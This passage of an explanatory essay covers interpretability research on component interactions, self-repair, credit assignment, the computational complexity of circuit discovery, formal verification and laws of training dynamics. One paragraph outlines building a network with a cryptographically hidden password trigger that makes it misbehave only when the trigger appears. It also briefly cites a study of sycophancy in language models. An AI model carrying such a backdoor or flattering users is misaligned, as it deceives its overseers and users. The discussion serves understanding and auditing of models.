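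Interactions also make it harder to find the set of components with the largest joint effect. The simplest search, top-k, measures each component alone and takes the k best. A greedy search adds one component at a time and retests all the remaining ones after each addition, so it accounts for interactions with those already in the set. Selecting 40% of the 384 heads in GPT-2 medium takes about 47,000 evaluations with a greedy search, compared with 384 for top-k.

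Yan and colleagues instead give each component a number from 0 to 1. At 0 the component keeps its own activations, at 1 it takes those from the altered run, and in between it mixes the two. Gradient descent adjusts all the numbers at once, while a penalty pushes most of them to 0 and the rest to 1. The table shows how long each search took and the gender-bias score it reached with 40% of the heads, measured on the 44 sentences of WinoGender.

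| Model | Top-k | Greedy | Dials |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.044 (0.5 min) | 0.050 (23 min) | 0.049 (0.8 min) |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.205 (2.8 min) | 0.237 (357 min) | 0.233 (1.6 min) |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.188 (29 min) | too slow | 0.212 (3.5 min) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.366 (10 min) | too slow | 2.449 (1.9 min) |

In the two smallest models, top-k ignored interactions and still scored only 12% to 14% below greedy. Ranking heads by their separate effects is therefore a reasonable first attempt there, and in GPT-2 small it is also the fastest. In Llama-3.2-1B, however, the top-k score fell from 0.450 with 10% of the heads to 0.366 with 40%, which suggests that heads with useful effects on their own interfered with each other. The dials scored 0.366 with 10% of the heads, which was worse than top-k, but they did much better than top-k with larger sets.

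For MLP neurons in GPT-2 small, on another set of sentences and with up to 15% of the neurons, the figures are 141 for top-k and 8,655 for the dials. Their natural logarithms are about 5.0 and 9.1, which is a much smaller gap but still a real one.

Patching a larger set of heads can change the output less. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched all 26 heads of the Mary and John circuit, the output fell by 4.75. When they patched all 144 heads in the model, it fell by only 3.68. Patching the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the output by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already patched. The effect of these heads depends on whether the circuit is patched, so an analyst can't assign them a single effect and add it to others.

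### Tests on larger models

GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights, well over a thousand times fewer than the Qwen3-235B model discussed earlier. Newer studies have found interactions in larger models, but most of these studies tested only a few cases.

*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) compared the effect of ablating one attention head and one MLP layer together with the sum of their separate effects, in each of three circuits in a model with 1.5 billion weights. It found a non-negligible interaction in all three. The study used the first head and the first MLP layer in each circuit rather than picking pairs that looked likely to interact, but three cases are too few to show how common interactions are.

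*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) studied induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. This helps a model predict a sequence it has already seen once. In four models, removing the five strongest induction heads and separately removing the rest of their group did damage that added up to well over the damage from removing the whole group, as happens when both parts are necessary. In Pythia-2.8B, the group contained 443 of the 1,024 heads, and removing it destroyed 97.1% of the benefit from repetition. Removing the same number of heads from outside the group destroyed 2.9%.

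How far effects fail to add up can vary with the behaviour under study, even within a single model. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear), reports that removing ten heads together had 0.963 times their summed effect for one kind of sycophancy, and between 1.27 and 1.48 times for two others. The study interprets the higher figures as dependencies between heads, but it measured effects by KL divergence, which reflects how far the model's probabilities have moved. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change. Two equal changes to the logits in the same direction therefore give four times the divergence of one, or twice the sum of their separate divergences, even if the changes add exactly. Heads that change the logits in similar directions could produce a ratio of 1.48 without interacting at all.

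### Self-repair

When one component stops working, later components often make up for part of what is lost. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed whole attention layers from a language model while it was recalling facts, and found that another layer would compensate. This surprised them because the model had been trained without dropout, a technique that encourages redundancy by switching off random parts of a network during training. They also found that removing a layer usually affected only a few of the layers after it.

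Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single attention heads on ordinary text. Each head adds its output to a running total that passes through the network, and part of this output raises the logit of the correct token directly. They compared the loss of this direct effect with the change in the logit:

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

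If a head contributes 0.5 directly to a logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many later-layer heads across several families of models. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it overshot, and the model did better without the head. They concluded that self-repair probably had no single explanation and followed no simple rule.

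They traced perhaps 30% of it to normalisation, a step that divides the running total by its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the divisor shrinks and everything that remains gets larger, without any component having to detect the loss. If the divisor shrinks by 2%, a logit of 15 rises by about 0.3, which could offset most of a lost direct effect of 0.5.

In the Mary and John circuit, most of the repair has a cause other than normalisation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that removing the three main heads lowered the output only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their original activations lowered the output by a further 0.57. With the normalisation step also held fixed, the backups' effects still grew by about 80% as much as before.

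The word "backup" may be too simple, however. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that when the main heads stopped working, three of the eight backup heads had about the same effect as before, while another's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31. The team used activations from an altered sentence as replacements, so differences between the two methods might explain some of the disagreement.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) gives a simpler account of how a later component can compensate. Suppose component C adds 1.0 to the correct logit and a later component always subtracts 40% of whatever C adds, so together they contribute 0.6. Removing C takes away its 1.0, but the later component no longer subtracts 0.4, so the logit falls by only 0.6. An observer would record 0.4 of self-repair, although the later component is following the same rule as before. Removing the later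 component alone raises the logit by 0.4. The two separate effects therefore sum to 0.2, but removing both components lowers the logit by 0.6. In the earlier examples, A and B sat side by side and needed a nonlinear step to interact, but a component that feeds another can interact with it even in a linear network.

Ahmad and colleagues tested the idea on true and false statements in four models with between 7 and 9 billion weights. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The experimenters turned this core signal down by degrees, from its normal value (λ = 1) through a neutral midpoint (λ = 0) to its value for the opposite statement (λ = −1). If later components only switched on after a failure, their contributions would stay flat and then rise. Instead, most followed a straight line:

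contribution(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that does not depend on the core, and γ is the coupling strength. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those had a negative slope, meaning that they opposed the core. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at three values of λ and fixed them before testing two more values. The median error was 9% of the range over which a unit's contribution varied. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked.

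These results may not be typical, because they cover one task with one-word answers and the units all promoted or suppressed words related to truth. The lines also no longer fit beyond λ = −1, where the response levels off. Within that range, interactions are quite predictable, and the experimenters could forecast a unit's contribution at other settings after measuring it at three.

### Sharing out credit

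The Shapley value, introduced earlier as a rule for dividing credit, takes account of how a part performs with and without the others. Let v(S) be the performance when only the parts in S are present. With n parts, the credit for part i is

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is what i adds when it joins S, and the first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i.

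With two parts there are two orders, each with a weight of one half, and the formula reduces to

φ(A) = effect(A) + ½ I(A,B)

This gives 0 + ½ when either part suffices and 1 − ½ when both are necessary, so A's share is half a unit in both cases. The Shapley value splits the interaction equally between the parts, so nobody can recover it from the final shares. With more parts, each interaction is split equally among all its members. Calculating every share exactly also requires the performance of every possible set of parts, which is infeasible for a large network.

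Sparse interaction methods keep the interactions separate and search for the few that matter. If most interactions are close to zero, a short list of separate effects and interactions can reproduce the output. The list for "either suffices" contains only an interaction of +1. The list for "both are necessary" contains two separate effects of 1 and an interaction of −1, so the two cases no longer look alike.

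SPEX and ProxySPEX, two methods published in 2025, search for a short list of important interactions among parts, usually words or passages in a prompt. They hide many combinations of these parts and record how the model's output changes. SPEX chooses the combinations using techniques from error-correcting codes, which locate a few errors in a long message without checking every possible pattern. ProxySPEX trains a set of decision trees to imitate the model's responses and then extracts interactions from the trees. It needs fewer runs because when an interaction among many parts is important, interactions among smaller groups of those parts tend to be important too. ProxySPEX has also found interactions between attention heads. Both methods depend on the list being short, and even if they fit the tested combinations well, they could miss an interaction that rarely appeared in them.

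### When effects nearly add up

In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024), Shah, Ilyas and Madry provided the main evidence that effects add up. They removed random sets of components from image classifiers and language models, and fitted a surrogate model that gave each component one number. The sum of the numbers for a new random set predicted the network's output with that set removed well, even though the surrogate had no interaction terms.

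This is compatible with strong interactions, because each number is an average over many states of the other components. Suppose an experimenter removes A and B independently, each with probability ½, and fits the best additive formula to the damage:

| Parts removed | Either suffices: actual | Predicted | Both necessary: actual | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −¼ | 0 | ¼ |
| One | 0 | ¼ | 1 | ¾ |
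| Both | 1 | ¾ | 1 | 1¼ |

The best additive formula assigns ½ to each part, as the Shapley value does, whether both parts are necessary or either one is enough. It accounts for two thirds of the variation in damage in each case. If the experimenter removes each part only 10% of the time, the best additive formula accounts for 95% of the variation when both parts are necessary, but only 18% when either is enough. An additive surrogate can therefore fit very well even when the interaction is as large as the effects.

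Random removal also rarely removes a component together with its backups. If an experimenter removes a random 10% of the heads, a particular pair will both be missing about 1% of the time, and a particular trio about 0.1%. Adding up individual effects may therefore predict the effect of removing an average random set well, but still fail when someone deliberately removes every head that does a particular job. The same caution applies to surrogates that add up the effects of training examples.

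The patching results suggest conditions for near-additivity other than the use of very similar sentences. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 small networks that a compiler had built from written programs, and in 99 of them the interaction between each component and its bypass was effectively zero. The compiler stores each variable separately, so researchers may find their methods more reliable on such networks than on trained ones.

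How closely effects add up can also depend on the depth of the components, at least for some interventions. *Emotion Is Not External Knowledge* (2026) combined two techniques that adjust the attention of selected heads, and compared the joint improvement with the sum of the separate improvements. When the two groups of heads lay at similar depths, the joint improvement was 95.8% of the sum in a Gemma3 model and 118.5% in a Qwen3 model. Moving one group to much earlier layers reduced these figures to 79.4% and 70.0%. In a LLaMA3 model, the groups were initially about nine layers apart, and bringing them together raised the figure to 108%. Heads in the same layer cannot receive each other's output, which removes one source of interaction, but they can still affect the same later components.

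## Could a faster algorithm make full causal analysis possible?

A model with 1,200 attention heads has 719,400 pairs of heads and 287,280,400 triples. A computer that tested 1,000 combinations a second would finish the pairs in 12 minutes and the triples in a little over three days, but groups of four would take almost three years. The heads have 2¹²⁰⁰ subsets, or about 10³⁶¹. If full causal analysis means a complete table with a separate effect for each subset, no algorithm could produce it for a model of this size, because the table would be too long to store.

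People usually want something much shorter than the table, such as the smallest set of heads that can produce a behaviour. An algorithm might find that set without trying every subset. Whether such an algorithm exists is a question for complexity theory, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size.

### Why a large search space is not enough

Some questions about learned models can be answered quickly despite having an astronomical number of possible answers, just as navigation software quickly finds the shortest of the many routes between two cities. A perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the total reaches a threshold. Suppose a bank's perceptron uses 1,200 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, and a rejected applicant asks for the smallest set of facts that would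 have to change for approval. There are 2¹²⁰⁰ possible sets, but each change raises or lowers the total by a fixed amount. The bank can therefore sort the facts by how much changing each one would raise the total, then change them in that order until the total reaches the threshold.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) show in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* that this method always works for perceptrons, because the effects on the total are additive. They prove that the same question is NP-complete for networks with hidden layers, where effects can interact.

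A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, where "quickly" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is both NP-hard and in NP. In more than fifty years, nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem. Most computer scientists believe none exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

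An NP-hard problem may still have a fast method that gets close to the best answer. It may also be fixed-parameter tractable, which means that the running time grows very fast only with some quantity that stays small in practice. Suppose a town wants to put cameras at ten junctions so that every road has a camera at one end or the other. Any road without a camera needs one at one of its two ends, so a search can try both ends, then do the same for another uncovered road. Each choice uses up a camera, so there are at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of choices, however large the town is. Suppose instead that a host wants to find ten guests at a party who all know one another, which mathematicians call a clique. Both problems are NP-complete, but as Barceló and colleagues explain, experts believe that the clique problem has no method whose running time grows so slowly with the number of guests.

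### Finding circuits

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked how hard it is to find various kinds of circuit in multilayer perceptrons, plain networks of neurons that also form the MLP layers of language models. Each question has a local version, about one or more given inputs, and a global version, about every possible input. In the table, "hard" means that no fast method exists unless P = NP.

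| What the analyst wants | Given inputs | Every input |
|---|---|---|
| A circuit of limited size that works on its own | Hard | Harder still |
| A few neurons whose removal changes the output | Hard | Hard |
| A few neurons that, when patched, produce another input's output | Hard | Hard |
| A few neurons that overlap with every working circuit | Hard | Hard |
| Proof that removing any few neurons changes nothing | Hard | Hard |
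| Neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not another | Fast | Unknown |
| A working circuit with at least one neuron known to be essential to it | Fast | Unknown |

The global version of the first question is harder because the analyst has to choose a circuit and then rule out a mismatch on any input. Even a machine that could instantly solve any problem in NP would probably not make this easy.

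The proof for the local version turns the party problem into a network. To find out whether four of the guests all know one another, we build a network with one input neuron, a neuron for each guest, a neuron for each pair of guests who know each other, and one output neuron. The input switches on all the guest neurons. Each pair neuron computes max(0, a + b − 1), where a and b are the values of its two guest neurons, so it switches on only if both of them are on. The output neuron switches on only if at least six pair neurons are on, because four people form six pairs.

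A circuit of at most 12 neurons that gives the same output as the full network has to include the input, the output and six pair neurons, which leaves room for only four guests. Four people with six acquaintances among them must all know one another. A fast method for finding small circuits would therefore also find cliques quickly, which would make every other problem in NP quick to solve. The pair neurons use the "both are necessary" arrangement from the two-part example, so the difficulty comes from interactions.

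The same network always has four layers, every connection has a weight of 0 or 1, and the size of the circuit depends only on the size of the clique. So shallow networks, small weights and small circuits do not make the problem fixed-parameter tractable, even in combination. Limiting the total number of neurons does, but only because the analyst can then try every subset of them.

Accepting an approximate answer doesn't make these searches fast either. Adolfi and colleagues rule out fast methods that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest circuit, and fast methods that can get within any chosen percentage of the smallest size, taking longer for smaller percentages. They also rule out several kinds of randomised method. For sufficient circuits, their proof about percentages does not by itself exclude a weaker guarantee, such as a circuit never more than twice the smallest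 size. Counting the working circuits is also hard, so someone who finds one can't easily tell how many other explanations would fit equally well.

### Questions with fast answers

An analyst who accepts a circuit that may contain unneeded neurons can find one quickly. Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit quasi-minimal if it works and contains at least one known neuron whose removal breaks it. The search for one lists the neurons in any order and removes the first half. If the rest still works, the search removes more, and if it fails, the search puts some back, halving the range each time. The whole network works and an empty one doesn't, so at some point in the list removing one more neuron must cause a failure, and the search always finds such a point. With 1,200 components, it takes about 11 tests.

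However, the circuit may contain many neurons that do nothing useful. Adolfi and colleagues argue that the usual one-at-a-time circuit searches probably succeed because they solve this easier problem. The searches run too quickly to solve the harder problem in every case. Solving the easier problem could also explain why they often return circuits with unnecessary parts.

Testing every combination of a few components is also manageable, though the hard part is choosing the right ones. If a researcher suspects that 20 components back one another up, those 20 have 1,048,576 subsets. At 1,000 tests a second, testing them all on one input takes about 17 minutes and shows every interaction among the 20 on that input. The number of subsets doesn't depend on the size of the network, although each test takes more compute in a larger one.

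### Explaining and checking outputs

An analyst can ask which parts of the input led to a decision instead of studying the network's internal components. Barceló and colleagues consider the smallest "sufficient reason", meaning the smallest set of input values that guarantees the output whatever the other values are. If an automated journal editor rejects a paper, for example, the smallest sufficient reason might be that the paper is over ten pages long and in small type. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is fast for perceptrons but NP-complete even for decision trees, which people usually regard as easy to interpret. It is harder still for multilayer networks, where even checking that a proposed reason is sufficient is hard.

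They also looked at counting how many inputs a model accepts. That is fast for decision trees but hard for perceptrons, even though a perceptron only adds up its inputs and compares the total with a threshold. This has a direct consequence for Shapley values. In a common version, the model's performance with a set of features is its average output when those features keep their actual values and the others are random. All the shares then add up to

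model's output on this input − model's average output on random inputs

The Shapley values for an input add up to the model's output on that input minus its average output over all possible inputs. Running the model once gives the output, so anyone who had the exact Shapley values could work out the average. If the model outputs only 0 or 1, multiplying the average by the number of possible inputs gives the number of inputs for which it outputs 1. Computing exact Shapley values is therefore at least as hard as counting those inputs. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved in 2021 that the two problems are equally hard when the features are independent.

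If we remove the threshold so that the perceptron outputs its total, the difficulty disappears, because each feature's share is its own contribution minus that contribution's average. *Additive Models Explained*, a 2025 paper by Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, studies a broader class of models that add up a separate function of each feature. It found that some explanations are hard to compute even for these models, depending on which inputs are possible and whether the model outputs a number or a category.

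Approximate answers are often much easier to get. Running any model on 10,000 random inputs estimates the proportion it accepts to within about one percentage point. Random samples can miss rare cases entirely, but Barceló and colleagues show that, for perceptrons, a fast method can estimate the number of accepted inputs with a small percentage error even when that number is tiny. Under standard assumptions, no such method exists for multilayer networks.

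Verification means checking whether any input in a given range leads to a forbidden output. This is NP-hard too, as Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 for networks built from neurons like those above. With inputs of 0 or 1, max(0, 1 − a) computes "not a", and max(0, a + b − 1) computes "a and b". A network of these two kinds of neuron can represent any logical formula, so deciding whether the network can ever output 1 is as hard as deciding whether the formula can ever be true, which was the first problem shown to be NP-complete.

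It can be hard to prove that even a single input is unnecessary. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, studies whether a sensor or data field can be removed without changing any of a system's decisions. The input must stay if any two cases differ only in that input and need different decisions, so proving that it can be removed requires ruling out every such pair. Simas proves that this is hard when the system is a compact program, even if it chooses between only two actions.

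Simas also audited a small classifier of handwritten digits whose input is an image divided into 16 blocks, each with one of four brightness levels. Eleven blocks were enough to preserve all its predictions on 510 test inputs, but 15 were needed for all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible inputs. Many possible inputs don't look like handwriting, so 11 might be closer to what a user needs, but the test inputs alone can't establish that. The larger audit was feasible because the classifier was a decision tree with 121 leaves. Each leaf covers a simple range of inputs, so comparing at most 7,260 pairs of leaves was enough to check all 4.3 billion inputs.

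### Are trained networks hard cases?

An NP-hardness proof shows that no fast method works on every network, if P ≠ NP, but not that any particular network is hard to analyse. Nobody would train the party network, and trained networks may have regularities that a good algorithm could exploit, as Simas's audit exploited the structure of a tree. The near-straight-line responses that Ahmad and colleagues measured in later components may be one such regularity. Other NP-complete problems are often manageable in practice. Adolfi and colleagues show how to translate the local search for a small circuit into a question about logical formulas, which existing programs often handle well.

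Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their worst-case analysis may miss what determines the difficulty in practice. Adolfi and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that experiments so far are evidence against trained networks having a structure that makes the problem easier, because circuit-finding programs often return circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary. This evidence is weak, since the programs could fail because they are poorly designed, even if the problem isn't hard. Adolfi and colleagues also point out that having many redundant circuits in a network makes it easier to find one but harder to defend it as the explanation.

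Someone could deliberately build a network that is hard to analyse. Neurons can carry out any logical calculation, so a network could check its input for a secret password and misbehave only when the password is present. The weights could store only a version of the password scrambled by a standard cryptographic scheme, and working out the trigger from them would then be as hard as cracking the password. A general method for finding every harmful behaviour would have to handle such networks, even if ordinary training never produced them.

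### Circuits with guarantees

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) tested the limits of exact methods on real trained networks. They gave a network and a candidate circuit the same input and used a verification program to check whether their outputs could ever differ by more than a set tolerance. The check covered every input within a small distance of three chosen images, an infinite set. To find a circuit, they started with the whole network and removed a component only if the verifier could prove that the outputs would stay within the tolerance.

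For comparison, they ran the same search but tested each removal only on the three images themselves. The verifier then checked whether the resulting circuits still worked across the surrounding region.

| Network's task | Components | Time with samples | Sampled circuits that held up | Time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding an aircraft on the ground | 8 | 0.01 s | 9.5% | 3 min |
| Reading handwritten digits | 31 | 0.31 s | 19.2% | 10 min |
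| Recognising traffic signs | 48 | 0.11 s | 27.6% | 17 min |
| Classifying small photographs | 72 | 0.23 s | 46.5% | 50 min |

All the circuits found with proof held up, which was guaranteed because the search never removed a component without proof. They were only about one to three components larger on average than the sampled circuits. The more informative result is that most of the sampled circuits failed on images very close to ones they had worked on.

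In those runs, Hadad and colleagues set the removed components to zero. They also certified circuits for every combination of values that the removed components could take across a region of inputs, which took about 90 minutes per circuit for the photograph network. Neither guarantee covers inputs outside the chosen regions.

A circuit can also seem minimal when it isn't. Suppose one component produces the behaviour and two others cancel each other out. Removing any one of the three breaks the circuit, but it still works without the two that cancel. Hadad and colleagues prove that their one-at-a-time search avoids this error if adding components to a working circuit can never break it, and they identify guarantees for which this condition holds. Even then, the search may miss a smaller circuit made of different components.

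To find the smallest possible circuit, Hadad and colleagues searched for sets of up to three components whose removal breaks the network. Every working circuit must include at least one member of each set, which puts a lower limit on its size. In some runs on the digit network, the circuit they had already found matched this limit, which proved that it was the smallest. That network has 4,991 sets of up to three neurons, whereas a model with 1,200 heads has about 288 million sets of up to three heads. At 20 seconds each, roughly the average per neuron in the digit network's simpler search, checking them all would take more than 180 years of computing time. Many computers could share the work, but each check would also need far more computation, because the digit network has only 10,479 weights and the smallest GPT-2 has about 12,000 times as many. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current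 verifiers are still limited on state-of-the-art models.

The evidence suggests that full causal analysis is intractable in two senses. In principle, no fast algorithm can find the smallest circuit or give an exact guarantee for every network, unless P = NP. In practice, the exact methods that Hadad and colleagues tested are far too slow for today's language models. A better algorithm could still make full analysis practical if trained networks have enough structure, but nobody has shown whether they do.

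## Which properties of a large network follow simple laws?

Most of the known simple laws for large networks describe single numbers that summarise many weights or inputs, such as a network's average error. They apply mainly to training. None of them predicts the answer to a particular prompt, but some are accurate enough to replace a long simulation or search, and they don't require knowing how each part of the network affects the others.

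### Why averages can be predictable

In Anderson's example of the sugar molecules, the proportion of each kind is steady because the variations of individual molecules largely cancel out.

If n independent parts have values that vary at random with a standard deviation of σ, their average has a standard deviation of σ/√n. With 10,000 parts and σ = 1, that is 0.01, so the average is almost certain to be close to its expected value, although each part remains unpredictable. Mathematicians call this concentration. It also holds for many quantities other than averages, provided no single part can change the result much.

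Correlated parts need not average out. If every pair of parts has a correlation of ρ, then

variance of the average = σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Adding more parts to an average reduces the variance from their independent fluctuations, but not the variance from the correlation between them. With 10,000 parts, each with a standard deviation of 1, a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation of the average from 0.01 to 0.1, and using a million parts would barely lower it. Averages are also unreliable when a few parts dominate. For example, the average wealth of a random group depends heavily on whether it includes a billionaire.

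The parts of a network affect one another, so independence is a poor assumption, but the argument can still hold if each part responds weakly to thousands of others. Each part is then effectively responding to the average of the others, which hardly fluctuates, so physicists replace them with a "mean field". In a network with one hidden layer, the output is a sum of contributions from all the neurons, and training adjusts each neuron according to the error in that output, so neurons affect one another only through the sum. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a 2026 post by a critic of the field, credits several groups with showing around 2018 that, in a suitable limit of infinite width, the population of neurons follows a deterministic equation. The equation gives the proportion of neurons that will end up with certain weights, but not which neurons they will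 be.

A mean-field description doesn't fit two attention heads that back each other up, because each responds strongly to one particular head. A mean-field law can be accurate for the population and still be useless for predicting what happens when someone removes both heads.

### Replacing a random matrix with a fixed one

Random matrix theory extends the same idea from lists of numbers to large tables of numbers. A deterministic equivalent is a fixed matrix that can replace a random one when calculating certain quantities, with an error that shrinks as the matrices grow.

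A linear model with d weights provides a simple example. It learns from n noiseless examples, fewer than the number of weights, with inputs drawn from a bell curve that favours no direction. Many settings of the weights fit the examples perfectly, and gradient descent that starts from zero finds the smallest. This solution is the true set of weights projected onto the directions that the examples happen to cover. The projection matrix P depends on every number in every example, but for calculating the error on new inputs it can be replaced as follows:

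P → (n/d) · I

where I is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged. The model therefore removes a share n/d of the error it started with. With 1,000 weights and 250 examples, it removes 25%, and different random draws of the examples change this by about 2 percentage points. With 100,000 weights and 25,000 examples, they change it by about 0.2 points.

The replacement works only for some calculations. For example, multiplying by a quarter can't stand in for a projection that is applied twice, because projecting twice gives the same result as projecting once, while multiplying by a quarter twice gives a sixteenth. Mathematicians therefore have to derive a separate equivalent for each kind of quantity.

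Many details of the random numbers do not matter. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic commentary by a researcher in the field, points out that large matrices behave alike even when their entries have quite different distributions. Simon and colleagues report that related calculations, which can also account for structure in real data, accurately predict the average test error of networks simplified to be linear in their weights. Trained networks are harder to predict because training creates correlations among the weights, which a formula for independent weights leaves out.

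### A quantity that training conserves

Some laws hold in every run and need no averaging. Consider a network with just two weights, f(x) = abx, and let the training steps become infinitely small, a version of gradient descent known as gradient flow. The loss depends on a and b only through their product. If g is the slope of the loss with respect to that product, then

da/dt = −bg and db/dt = −ag

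The rate of change of a² is 2a · da/dt, or −2abg, and b² changes at the same rate. So a² − b² stays constant throughout training, whatever the data.

This can give the final weights without a simulation. If a starts at 5 and b at 1, then a² − b² is 24. If the data call for a product of 35, infinitely many pairs would do, including 35 and 1. Only 7 and 5 also keep the difference at 24 with both weights positive, so gradient flow has to end there. The law also reduces the two equations to one. Writing p for the product and D for the conserved difference,

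dp/dt = −√(D² + 4p²) · g

When D is large, the square root hardly changes and the network learns like a model with a single weight. When D is zero, learning is slow while p is small and speeds up as p grows.

The law comes from a symmetry. Doubling a and halving b leaves the function unchanged, so the loss is constant along the curve of such rescalings. The gradient has no component along this curve, so gradient flow always moves at right angles to it. For these two weights, this keeps a² − b² constant. In 1918, the mathematician Emmy Noether proved a similar result for physics, where continuous symmetries lead to the conservation of energy and momentum.

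With matrices in place of single weights, a two-layer linear network is f(x) = W₂W₁x. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the product W₂W₁, then

dW₁/dt = −W₂ᵀG and dW₂/dt = −GW₁ᵀ

where ᵀ means swapping a matrix's rows and columns. Both W₁W₁ᵀ and W₂ᵀW₂ then change at the rate −(W₂ᵀGW₁ᵀ + W₁GᵀW₂), so their difference is constant:

W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ = constant

With 100 neurons in the hidden layer, this law fixes 5,050 separate numbers. In deeper linear networks, the same law holds for each pair of neighbouring layers.

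Networks with nonlinear steps keep some of these symmetries. If a neuron outputs max(0, u), doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones doesn't change the network's output. Gradient flow therefore conserves the difference between the sum of the squared incoming weights and the sum of the squared outgoing weights. Simon and colleagues list other conserved quantities that arise from normalisation layers, the scores that a model turns into probabilities, and the matrices that control attention.

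Real training takes finite steps, so the law holds only approximately. For the two-weight network, one step with learning rate η multiplies a² − b² by exactly 1 − η²g². With η = 0.01 and g = 1, the difference shrinks by one part in 10,000 per step. Random batches of data also break the law, though Simon and colleagues describe this effect as weak and predictable.

### The stability threshold

Finite steps also impose a limit on curvature. Near the bottom of a valley, the loss along one direction is roughly ½hx², where x is the distance from the lowest point and h is the curvature. The slope is hx, so one step of gradient descent gives

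x → x − ηhx = (1 − ηh)x

If h is greater than 2/η, the multiplier is below −1, so each step overshoots the minimum and lands further from it than before. At a learning rate of 0.01, the threshold is 200. A curvature of 150 gives a multiplier of −0.5, and the error halves with each step. A curvature of 210 gives −1.1, and the error grows 117-fold in 50 steps.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that successful training usually reaches this threshold. They tracked the sharpness, the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. The sharpness rose steadily until it reached the threshold, 2/η, then stayed at or just above it while the loss went up and down but fell in the long run. This happened in eleven networks trained on 5,000 small photographs, with either of two loss formulas, and in a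 transformer (the design behind today's language models) trained on text.

The learning rate alone therefore predicts the sharpness late in training. In one experiment, Cohen and colleagues let the sharpness settle at 200, then cut the learning rate so that the threshold became 300. The sharpness immediately began rising again and stopped near 300. In another network, training with very small steps raised the sharpness from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. Cohen and colleagues calculated that staying below the threshold throughout would have required at least 16,622 steps, whereas a learning rate of 0.16 finished training in 329.

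The calculation for a perfect quadratic doesn't explain why the oscillations stop growing. Damian and colleagues found the reason in a term that it leaves out. Let S be the sharpness, u the direction in which it occurs, and x the current distance from the centre of the oscillation. The gradient is then approximately

∇L + xSu + ½x²∇S

where ∇L and ∇S are the gradients of the loss and the sharpness at the centre. The middle term changes sign as the network swings from side to side, so it averages to zero. The last term contains x², which is positive on both sides, so every step also moves the weights towards lower sharpness. Larger swings push harder. Once the sharpness falls below 2/η, the swings die down and it can rise again.

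When several directions oscillate at once, they affect one another and the exact path is often chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, predicted the smoothed path instead. For one oscillating direction, it follows

dw/dt = −η [∇L + ½σ²∇S]

where w is the smoothed set of weights and σ² is the average of x². Simulating the swings is unnecessary, because only one value of σ² holds the sharpness at the threshold:

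σ² = 2 ⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ / |∇S|²

The numerator measures how fast ordinary descent would raise the sharpness, and the denominator measures how strongly the swings lower it. In a small image-recognising transformer, the real weights stayed close to this path for thousands of steps but drifted steadily away from the gradient flow path. The formula also matched the measured size of the swings. The derivation is informal, so most of the support comes from matches like these on several kinds of network. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) rigorously analyses why training ends close to the threshold, but for a simple function built for the purpose.

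All of this assumes that every training step uses the whole training set, which almost nobody does in practice. The 2021 experiments showed that sharpness doesn't always settle at a fixed value when training uses random batches. Larger learning rates and smaller batches still lead to lower sharpness, so we can predict the direction of the effect without being able to predict the value. Researchers also have no accepted explanation for why sharpness rises in the first place.

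### Two kinds of infinitely wide network

Theorists often simplify a network by letting the number of neurons in each layer grow without limit. The result depends on how they scale the output. For a network with one hidden layer of N neurons and a single input, one choice is

f(x) = (1/√N) · Σᵢ aᵢ max(0, wᵢx)

At the start of training the weights are random, so the N terms partly cancel and their sum is about √N in size. Dividing by √N gives an output of ordinary size. During training, however, all the neurons can shift in whichever direction helps, and shifts that push the sum the same way add up in proportion to N. With a million neurons, moving each one by about 0.001 is enough to change the output by about 1. As N grows, each neuron's movement shrinks towards zero.

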